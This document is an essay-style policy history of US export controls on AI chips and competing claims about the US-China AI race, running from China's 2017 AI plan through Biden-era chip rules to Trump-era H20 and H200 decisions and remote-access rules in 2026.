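|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion | China will have caught up |
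| 2025 | Major theoretical breakthroughs, and *some* technologies and applications at a world-leading level | More than 400 billion | China will be better than the United States |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications, making China the world's main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion | China will dominate the AI industries |

Schmidt's version of the 2025 target was stronger than the original, but his own forecast was more cautious. When an audience member asked about the next five years, he assumed that the United States would stay ahead but that China would catch up fast and might be about level by the end. He compared the moment to Sputnik and wanted more research funding, as well as visas for foreign scientists, including Iranians he hoped to hire for Google. He would accept a national effort driven by either fear or a wish to lead, saying "I don't care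 how we get there". He seems to have used the threat from China at least partly to get policies he wanted anyway. But Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reports that he avoided the term "arms race", partly because AI is more than a weapon.

Others repeated the exaggeration. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) said China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2025, five years before the date in the plan. It also declared that America's unchallenged supremacy in technology was over.

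The plan's translators were calmer, though they did not all agree. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa, with many wishes and little about how to fulfil them. He thought its main concerns were domestic, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan as a declining science ministry's attempt to stay relevant, and expected private companies to do most of the leading. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) added that those companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Elsa Kania, a specialist in the Chinese armed forces, took the ambition more seriously and thought China might surpass the United States.

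*AI Superpowers* (2018), by Kai-Fu Lee, made the best-known case for China's prospects. Lee had run Google's business in China and now invested in Chinese start-ups. He accepted that Americans led in research but argued that the important discoveries had already been made. Success now depended on applying them, he thought, and China had the advantage because it had more data, tougher entrepreneurs and a helpful government. Lee divided AI into four kinds and estimated that within five years China would lead in two, draw level in a third and stay behind in the fourth, business software. He based these estimates on his judgement as an investor, without measurements. They also depended on his claim about discoveries, but the large language models that followed required new research and enormous numbers of chips.

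President Trump's executive order of February 2019, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, started from the opposite claim, that the United States led the world in AI research and use, and gave no figures to support it. The order directed agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets and to protect the technology from strategic competitors. It did not name China and provided no new funding.

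### What to control

In 2018, Congress told the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that needed export controls, and the department considered including AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published its advice in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). CSET assumed that democratic countries led in AI and examined which parts of the technology they could withhold.

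CSET expected that export controls on general-purpose AI software would probably fail while hurting American companies and their relations with the government. Encryption controls had run into the same problem in the 1990s because foreigners could write the software themselves. Existing rules covered most programs made for a specific military use.

The machines that make advanced chips were the best target. They are very hard to build, and the few companies that can build them are in a handful of democracies allied with the United States. Whoever controls these machines can therefore influence who is able to make advanced chips later.

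CSET advised against wider controls on chips for now. It argued that Washington and its allies should first control the machines used to make them, because withholding only the chips would give China a reason to build its own factories and leave it able to equip them. This argument requires only an allied lead in one kind of equipment, which is much easier to check than a US lead in AI as a whole.

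### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, in 2018, with Schmidt as its chair and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice chair. Its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sold computing services to the government. The commission published its *Final Report* in March 2021.

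The commission believed that the United States was ahead in AI but losing its lead. It wrote that American technological predominance was under threat "for the first time since World War II", which overlooks Sputnik and the alarm about Japan. It also warned that China could become the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that China was already a peer in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications. They also wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", which was mainly a complaint about how slowly their own government was adopting the technology.

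The executive summary and the letter offer few measurements of who led in AI, but they are much more specific about chips. The United States no longer made the most advanced chips, and most of the world's supply of them came from a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China. The danger was therefore more that China might cut off everyone's supply than that it made better chips.

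The commission asked for far more money than the *Gathering Storm* committee had. It wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year until reaching $32 billion in 2026, which implies a start of about $1 billion. Schmidt and Work suggested perhaps $35 billion more for chip factories. The commission also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment with allies, as CSET had proposed. Schmidt gave a similar reason for controls in Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), saying that hardware is much easier to control than algorithms, which spread across borders.

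The commission's argument mixed several of the explanations. It feared decline, wanted to protect a lead, and believed that AI brings "significant first-mover advantages", a mild form of the stakes explanation. The members' companies also stood to gain from some of the spending. Yet the commission did not want to cut China off. The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* quotes its view that the United States could compete without ending joint research or all technology trade.

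### Sullivan's charge of complacency

In a July 2021 speech published by the White House, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, partly blamed earlier American attitudes for the country's weaker position in technology. The United States had more than 35 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990, and its share had since fallen by two-thirds. Sullivan accused China of stealing technology and breaking trade rules with its subsidies, but he also said that Americans had "seemed to take for granted" that their advantages were permanent, and that both parties had been averse to industrial policy for decades.

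The charge is fair for factories but less so for technology in general. Clinton's officials had worried constantly about the computer industry's lead, but they paid much more attention to where companies sold their computers than to where they made their chips. The United States had also lost its place at the leading edge of chipmaking to Taiwan, a friendly supplier, not to China.

Sullivan repeated a version of the old comparison of engineers, saying that China graduated four times as many students in science and technology as the United States. China also has about four times as many people. More encouragingly, he said that about nine in ten foreign students who earned AI doctorates in the United States took jobs there. He thought the United States could still secure its leadership if Congress paid for research and chip factories, and said the administration was working with allies to prepare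 export controls for "intense technology competition".

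## Chip controls under Biden, 2022 to January 2025

Sullivan explained the purpose of the coming controls in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the Commerce Department issued them. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain technologies, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This went beyond the AI commission's recommendation. Eighteen months earlier, the commission had asked for a lead of at least two generations.

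The two aims lead to different rules. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years and is twice as fast as the last. If Washington always lets China buy chips that are two generations old, China will always have a quarter of the best speed. If Washington instead fixes the limit at today's best speed, China will have half the best speed after two years and an eighth after six, unless it learns to make faster chips itself. Clinton's officials had kept raising their limits as ordinary computers caught up with them.

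### What Sullivan assumed about American standing

In the September speech, Sullivan described American science and technology as an "edge" to preserve, and the country's appeal to foreign scientists as an advantage "that's ours to lose". In chip manufacturing, by contrast, he said the $52 billion that Congress had just approved was meant to "restore" American leadership. He also warned that there was "nothing inevitable" about keeping the country's strengths and that it faced a competitor "determined to overtake" it. Sullivan was describing the United States as the leader in a race, but he gave no figures for how close the competitor was in chips or AI.

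He argued that the country needed a larger lead because chips are "foundational", meaning that progress in many other fields depends on them, not because the old lead had shrunk. He also thought that year's sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could wear down an enemy's army as well as keep technology out of its hands. In a speech on 12 October, published by the White House (2022), he called the United States "better positioned than any other nation" to shape the coming era. He mentioned democratic decline as a belief held by the world's major autocracies.

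William Reinsch, who had helped run Clinton's export controls, objected in CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* that Sullivan had ignored the cost to technology companies, which relied on export revenue and which the government was counting on for future inventions. Reinsch thought Sullivan was abandoning a long-standing policy of high fences around a small number of items. In October, Sullivan said he was putting that same policy into practice, under the name "small yard, high fence". Both were partly right, because the October rule covered few kinds of product, but much of the computing industry needed them.

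### The October 2022 rule

The Commerce Department gave mainly military reasons for its new rule. According to the rule, which its Bureau of Industry and Security published as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. The bureau mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 but did not say that the United States was falling behind. The rule began to take effect on 7 October, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots cannot explain it.

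A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The processing score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. Interconnect speed is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and chips with slow links spend more time waiting for each other's results.

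The Commerce Department would deny most applications by default. It also claimed authority over chips that foreign factories made with certain American technology or software, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by designing a chip of this class itself and having it made in Taiwan.

CSET had advised in 2020 that Washington should control chipmaking machines before it controlled more chips, but the Biden administration did both at once. It put certain advanced chipmaking machines on the control list. It also required a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew that it would help make advanced chips at a Chinese factory. For processors, "advanced" meant the 16- or 14-nanometre manufacturing generation or newer.

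Triolo points out in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that nobody in the industry considered 16 nanometres advanced in 2022, when the leading factories were already making chips at 7 and 5. He thinks the 16-nanometre threshold was badly drawn. But a government that wanted the largest possible lead would have had good reason to choose it, since a factory limited to 16 nanometres would be several generations behind.

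The rule also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if they supplied or serviced only foreign equipment that American law did not otherwise cover. The bureau had previously restricted such help mainly when the person knew that it would contribute to weapons or military intelligence. It argued that China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces had made it too hard to tell when help would have these uses. American companies withdrew their staff from Chinese factories and, as Triolo notes, then knew much less about what was happening there.

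### One chip under two rules

Nvidia's A100 was one of the main chips for training AI models. Nvidia advertised it at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and met the first condition. Its advertised interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second exactly met the second.

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. A month after the rule came out, Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that the company was selling a chip called the A800 in China. Its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. Otherwise, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, it was essentially an A100, so its processing score was still 4,992. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram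 it to exceed the limit. An analyst told Lee that it looked like a "repackaged A100", but he thought the slower links would clearly reduce performance in a data centre with thousands of chips.

A year later the government decided that the reduction was too small. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that some uncontrolled chips gave "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The revised rule, which took effect in November 2023, dropped the interconnect test. Any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, so the A800's slower links no longer exempted it.

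Buyers could still get around the rule another way, by buying a larger number of slower chips. The Clinton administration had faced the same problem when people linked ordinary computers into clusters. The bureau responded with a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. CSET describes density as a rough guide to how modern a chip is, because newer designs fit more computing into the same area. A chip that scored only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

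The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. If Nvidia had divided it into three chips, each with a third of the speed and area, each would have scored 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would still have had a density of 6.04, so each would have needed a licence. Without the density test, the government could have restricted these chips only by lowering the limit to 1,600 for all chips, which would also have restricted gaming chips and old data-centre chips that it did not want to control.

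| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect, gigabytes per second | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | Free | Licence |
| A third of an A100 (imaginary) | 1,664 | 600 | 6.04 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Under the 2023 rule, sellers had to notify the government 25 days before shipping some data-centre chips to China, even when the chips did not need a full licence. This requirement applied to chips with a score of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their density was 3.2 or more. The H20 fell just short of either threshold. Because the government no longer counted interconnect speed, Nvidia could also give the H20 faster links than the A100. Triolo writes that officials later realised the H20 was ideal for inference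 (running a finished model to answer users). Washington finished a rule aimed at training just as inference was becoming a larger part of the work of AI.

The 2023 revision also required a licence to export the best chips to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. The government would refuse most applications for countries under an American arms embargo. For the others it would usually grant a licence, unless the buyer had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence wherever they were. But they could still rent time on the same chips from American cloud companies, and the bureau had not yet found a way to regulate these rentals.

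### The worldwide rule of January 2025

The administration issued its last major chip rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes it as a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with new exceptions. The rule sorted countries into three groups. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies were exempt, about 120 other countries could import chips up to a cap, and China, Russia and other adversaries could not buy them. For the first time, the government also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

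Sullivan had previewed the rule in October 2024, when he said Washington had to "protect and promote" American AI at the same time. He later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted the world to run on American chips and AI, but favoured a limit on sales to Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia. The United States had depended on the Middle East for oil, and he did not want it to depend on the region for computing as well.

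The AI diffusion rule was based on the assumption that Washington could decide how many advanced chips most countries received. That requires a much stronger position than keeping the chips from China with the help of allies, which was the aim of the 2022 rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before then, the next administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports.

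### The stakes argument of 2024

While the government was revising its rules, two essays gave a more ambitious reason for keeping chips from China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* that October. The essays differ in tone and proposals, but together they argue for export controls on the basis that AI could improve itself.

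**AI will soon speed up its own development.** Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that by 2027 AI systems could do the work of AI researchers. Companies could then run millions of copies and fit a decade of improvements in algorithms into a year or less. Amodei wrote that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In October 2024 Sullivan said that some experts expected AI to build on itself within the decade, while others thought progress had slowed or soon would, and that the government had to prepare for both. Aschenbrenner also discussed a possible bottleneck, the chips that automated researchers would need for their experiments. This need makes an explosion of progress less likely, but it strengthens the case for controlling chips, because a country short of them would be held back more.

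**A small lead may become permanent.** Aschenbrenner measured progress in powers of ten and put a decade of algorithmic improvement at about five of them, or a factor of 100,000. If two countries follow the same path and one is *t* years ahead, the ratio between their AI systems is

10^(*r* × *t*),

where *r* is the number of powers of ten gained each year. At the normal rate of half a power a year, a lead of six months is worth 10^0.25, or about 1.8 times. If a decade of progress takes one year, *r* rises to 5, and the same six months are worth 10^2.5, or about 316 times.

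But the follower is still only six months behind. When progress slows again, it reaches the same level half a year later and the ratio falls back to 1.8. By this arithmetic, the leader's advantage is very large but brief, and it becomes permanent only if progress keeps accelerating or the leader uses those months to stop the follower. The follower may also copy the leader's work. Aschenbrenner complained at length about poor security at American laboratories, because a rival that stole a model's weights or the methods behind it could erase the lead in a day.

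**The leader can turn better AI into lasting power.** Aschenbrenner compared the possible military gap to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology defeated Iraq within weeks. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain than to compete. Triolo calls the supposed advantage theoretical and says there is no evidence that any armed force has gained a decisive new capability from generative AI. That is a fair description of today's armies, but the argument is about future systems. Amodei's own essay provides a better objection. He explains that even a very intelligent machine must wait for laboratory experiments, factories and human institutions. A six-month lead may therefore run out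 before the leader has finished building its weapons.

**The leader should deny its rival computing power now.** Amodei wanted democracies to block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Aschenbrenner put more weight on security and building data centres in America, partly because he thought China might make enough of its own chips and could build power stations faster than America could. Chips are still the easiest of these resources to withhold, as Schmidt had argued in 2021, because few factories can make the best ones and a new factory takes years to build.

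The case for denying China chips, like the case for export controls generally, depends on an American lead. If the United States were behind, faster progress would widen China's lead, and the United States might prefer an agreement for everyone to slow down.

The case for the controls also depends on the decisive period coming soon. Suppose the controls keep China two years behind instead of one until 2030, but also lead it to build an industry that lets it catch up after that. The controls would then help the United States if AI began to improve itself rapidly in 2028, but harm it if this happened in 2033. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, similarly expected the controls to limit China in the short term but was less sure of their effect if powerful AI had still not arrived by 2030.

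American decline is not part of this reasoning. The ratio depends on the size of the lead and the speed of progress, so a six-month lead gives the same ratio whether it has held for a decade or has just shrunk from two years. A shrinking lead would make the matter more urgent, and Aschenbrenner warned against complacency about China, but someone sure that the lead was growing could still accept every step of the argument.

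### Ahead at the frontier, behind in adoption

In the same interview, about six months after leaving office in January 2025, Sullivan said that the United States was "in the lead at the frontier", though one could debate by how much. He also said that it was "behind the curve" in using AI for national security, meaning its use by the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government, not the whole economy. He had given the same warning in October 2024, when he said that the country could have the best team and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field". He also feared that the country would squander its lead, a charge that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had made in 1983 when writing about Japan.

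Sullivan's argument combines confidence in an American lead with a complaint about decline, and the two call for different policies. Export controls protect the lead in models and chips, but they do not help a government office that has not bought the software. For that problem, Sullivan proposed faster purchasing, shared computers and standards that would give officials enough confidence to use AI.

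In the interview he described the original reason for the controls as "common sense": the United States should not supply a serious competitor with advanced chips that could give it military and intelligence advantages. He said that language models later changed the government's view of what the controls should cover. The rules are consistent with this account, since the 2022 rule mentions weapons and surveillance, while the 2023 rule refers repeatedly to "frontier" AI models. He considered transformative AI within a few years a distinct possibility to plan for, and he wanted the United States to develop it first. He therefore accepted part of the stakes argument, but he did not need all of it to justify the controls.

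Labenz thought the purpose of the controls had drifted. He said supporters had first wanted to deny China military applications, then frontier models, and now mainly hoped that America could run ten times as many AI workers. He suggested that an ordinary Chinese person might see this as an attempt to take away an AI doctor. Sullivan denied any such aim. He said Chinese technology companies had such close ties to the armed forces that nobody could enforce a rule allowing chips for civilian but not military use. If so, controls on military uses will also restrict civilian ones, even if that isn't the intent. Sullivan also rejected using an AI lead to change China's government, which Labenz took to be the aim of Amodei's proposed bargain.

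### Chinese self-reliance

In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods China could no longer buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in the same document that extended the controls to more chips and more countries. It said it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage and meant to keep the new ones as narrow as possible.

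Triolo, who advises companies on China, thinks the warning has come true. Chinese chipmakers that could no longer count on American tools turned to Chinese suppliers, the government increased its investment, and the leading Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China. American companies lost sales that would have helped pay for their research, as Clinton's officials had feared in 1999 when they argued for selling more computers abroad. He cites an April 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls imposed significant costs on the American companies that make the protected technologies.

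Beijing's spending on chips had already worried Obama's science advisers in 2017, so some of the growth since then would have happened without the controls. The controls on chipmaking machines were also meant to limit China's self-reliance by keeping the best tools out of its factories.

Sullivan also noted that the people who say the controls are strangling China often say that they do not work, and he saw "a pretty deep tension" between the two claims. This is a good answer to the fear that chip controls will drive China to war, which Labenz had asked about. It is a weaker answer to Triolo, because a control can fail to slow a country much today and still persuade it never to depend on American suppliers again.

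Triolo asks what the controls have slowed, given that Chinese laboratories keep releasing better models. We can't tell from those models, because nobody knows what the same laboratories would have built with unlimited American chips. But he is right that the government should have tried to estimate the controls' effect, and he says it did no cost-benefit analysis before the 2022 rule. People who expect AI to transform the balance of power before 2030 can accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the following decade in exchange for a lead now. Sullivan considered that timetable only possible, so this drawback mattered more for him, and he offered no estimate of it.

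## Trump's AI policy towards China, January 2025 to December 2026

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Over the next two years his administration abandoned Biden's worldwide rule on chip exports, blocked and then allowed sales of one Nvidia chip to China, and approved sales of a much faster one. In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in other countries. Most people who argued over these decisions agreed that the United States was ahead, but they disagreed about how far ahead it was and whether it should sell China its more advanced technology.

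### Two readings of DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1 appeared a week after Biden's diffusion rule. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) wrote in *Silent Saboteurs*, a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, that American policy swung in that week from "extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt". They examined assumptions behind the policy that might prove wrong, including that export controls would hold back China's own chipmaking and keep Chinese AI from competing outside China.

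Some saw R1 as a sign that the United States was losing ground. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* reports that people called it a "wake-up call" and a "Sputnik moment". China had seemed far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but its models were now approaching the best American ones despite ever tighter controls. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, concluded that American leadership was no longer guaranteed. It wanted Washington to promote American AI abroad before China supplied the world with its own. It did not ask for stricter controls, because it thought the diffusion rule had already pushed allies away.

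Supporters of export controls saw the same model, DeepSeek's R1, as evidence that the controls were working. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. R1 was impressive because the company had done so much with the chips it had, and American laboratories could copy its published methods and use them with many more chips.

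Suppose the quality of a model depends on a laboratory's computing power multiplied by how efficiently it uses that power. An American laboratory has 10 units of computing power, a Chinese one has 2, and both have an efficiency of 1. If the Chinese laboratory finds a method that is five times as efficient, it reaches 2 × 5 = 10 and draws level. Once the American laboratory adopts the method, it reaches 10 × 5 = 50, and its lead returns to five to one. People who spoke of Sputnik were thinking of the Chinese laboratory catching up, while supporters of export controls were thinking of the American lead returning.

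R1 is consistent with both readings, so the choice between them depends on later developments. If Chinese laboratories keep finding such methods first, or if extra computing power brings less and less improvement, the American advantage in chips matters little. R Street also thought that smuggling still gave China the computing power it needed. If so, R1 does not show what a laboratory can do when it lacks chips, and neither side can use it as proof.

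Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the episode to argue for controls. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* quotes him warning that DeepSeek was "beholden to an authoritarian government" that would act more freely abroad if it could match the United States in AI.

### The AI Action Plan and the H20

The new administration began by tightening chip export controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay just below the 2023 limits. In May, amid protests from industry and allies, the administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), but the replacement took 18 months.

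The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In an opening letter, Trump wrote that the United States had to "achieve and maintain" unquestioned technological dominance as a national security imperative. The phrase leaves unclear whether the country already had such dominance. At the launch he was more confident, saying that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it". Axios wrote that week that most experts thought America's lead was shrinking and was at most a couple of years.

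The plan's reason for seeking dominance applied whatever the size of that lead. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, its premise was that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. An official document was now using the stakes explanation, though without Aschenbrenner's account of how the advantage would arise. Axios objected that nobody had said where the finish line was, whereas "put a man on the moon" had been a goal anyone could understand.

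The plan also left open whether to sell AI technology to China. It called for exporting complete American packages of chips, models and software to allies, and for better enforcement of the controls on adversaries. Selling to China would help spread American technology around the world, but it would also give a rival more computing power. That same month, the administration put spreading American technology first and told Nvidia that it would license the H20 after all. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales.

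### The case for selling

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made the main case for selling chips to China. Huang argued that American companies competing abroad would help hold back their Chinese rivals, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, gives the other two parts of the argument, that tighter controls would only speed up China's effort to make its own chips and would waste a chance to keep China dependent on American ones.

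The dependence comes largely from software. Programmers write AI code for a particular maker's chips, and most of them know Nvidia's tools. A Chinese laboratory that moves to Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, has to rewrite its programs and retrain its staff. Few will do this while they can buy Nvidia's chips. If Washington stops the sales, all of them have to, and Huawei gains customers who pay for its next design and report faults in its chips. Clinton's officials made a similar argument about computers in 1999, though they worried more about losing revenue than about strengthening a Chinese competitor.

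This case assumes that American chips are well ahead, because nobody will depend on a product no better than the local one. It also assumes that Huawei could close the gap if it had the Chinese market to itself. Huang and his allies also expected AI to improve gradually, with no decisive moment to prepare for. On that view, the United States can accept stronger Chinese AI in the next few years in return for influence over a longer period.

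Selling chips to China gives the United States little leverage if China is already preparing to stop buying them. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 soon after Washington had allowed it, and Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to become self-reliant. The income from sales still mattered to Nvidia and, under the August agreement, to the US government.

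### The H200 and the case for denial

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Nvidia advertises the chip as performing about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a processing score of about 15,800 (990 × 16). That is more than three times the limit of 4,800 in the Biden rules and nearly seven times the H20's score.

The rule that followed on 15 January 2026, described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, moved chips of this class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the seller certified sufficient supply in the United States and had an independent American laboratory test the chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25 per cent tariff and a 50 per cent cap on volume. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy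 for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the exporter had to confirm that no banned user would have access to the chips, even remotely. The government was thus already worried about rented computing power inside China ten months before it restricted renting better chips elsewhere.

Opponents of these sales argued that China could not replace what Washington withheld. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production of AI chips, putting it at 800,000 in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 4 and then 2 per cent. The forecast depends at least as much on Nvidia as on Huawei. If Huawei's production grows fivefold but falls from 5 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's, Nvidia's output must grow about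 twelvefold in two years.

Comparing individual chips supports the same conclusion. In testimony from June 2026, David Feith put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's and said the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. That forecast relies partly on the companies' own product plans. Huawei's newest chip, then three months old, was still behind the H100 that Nvidia had introduced in 2022. If that comparison is right, China had no domestic equivalent of the H200, an improved H100. Foreign availability, the standard argument against export controls, therefore hardly applied, and Huawei could not have filled the gap quickly, whatever it might do with the revenue later.

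The case for denial assumes a large American lead in chips, which Feith thought was widening, partly because of the controls. It usually also assumes that the stakes are high. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI and only incidentally about semiconductors, because training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and models in 2030 may need millions. The two camps therefore disagreed much less about how far ahead American chips were than about how long the lead would last and what it was for.

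### A narrower gap in July 2026

In July 2026 new models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba surprised Washington. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts had put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. By Chow's account, the lead had shrunk to months by the time of R1 and now "seemingly" stood at weeks, though that figure depends heavily on how the lead is measured.

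Chow identified three questions for American policy: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get more of the world to use American AI. The first had become a practical question in June, when the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (see Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). There is no point in controlling access to American models unless they are better than what foreigners can get elsewhere, or in restricting Chinese models at home unless Americans want to use them. Officials were considering both, which suggests how uncertain they were about the country's position. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

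The July models were a problem for supporters of denial, because if computing power decides who leads and the American advantage in chips was growing, the gap between models should have grown too. Chinese laboratories may have used their chips more efficiently, as DeepSeek had. They may also have had far more computing power than China's factories and licensed imports could supply. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

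### China proposes controls of its own

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covered the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempted technology companies had already made public through open-source releases or papers. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, until a final list took effect, exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance.

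The proposal suggests that Beijing thought some Chinese AI was worth withholding, though it may equally have wanted something to concede in negotiations with Washington. The exemptions would let Chinese companies keep releasing their open models worldwide, which is how they had won many of their foreign users.

### Renting chips outside China

Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, but its user can be thousands of kilometres away. The 2023 rule restricted what Chinese companies could buy abroad but left them free to rent time on chips owned by, for example, a Malaysian company. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and only data and results moved between the two countries.

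When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, some companies were unsure whether Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence to buy advanced chips. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that they did and always had. One anonymous industry source estimated in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* that hundreds of thousands of these chips might have reached Chinese-linked buyers abroad by then. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

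Washington had known about the rentals for years. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Commerce Department could already have set conditions on remote use when it licensed chip exports, but had not done so. The paper suspected that this was strategic, because rentals showed the US government what Chinese companies were doing, preserved American companies' market share, and gave Washington something it could cut off later. The same arguments are made for selling chips, but the last is stronger for rentals, because remote access can be ended after it is granted, while a seller cannot take back a chip.

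Congress pressed for faster action on export controls. The House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to cloud computing. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) lists Senate bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, make the Commerce Department track where the chips go, and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

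### The Megaspeed case

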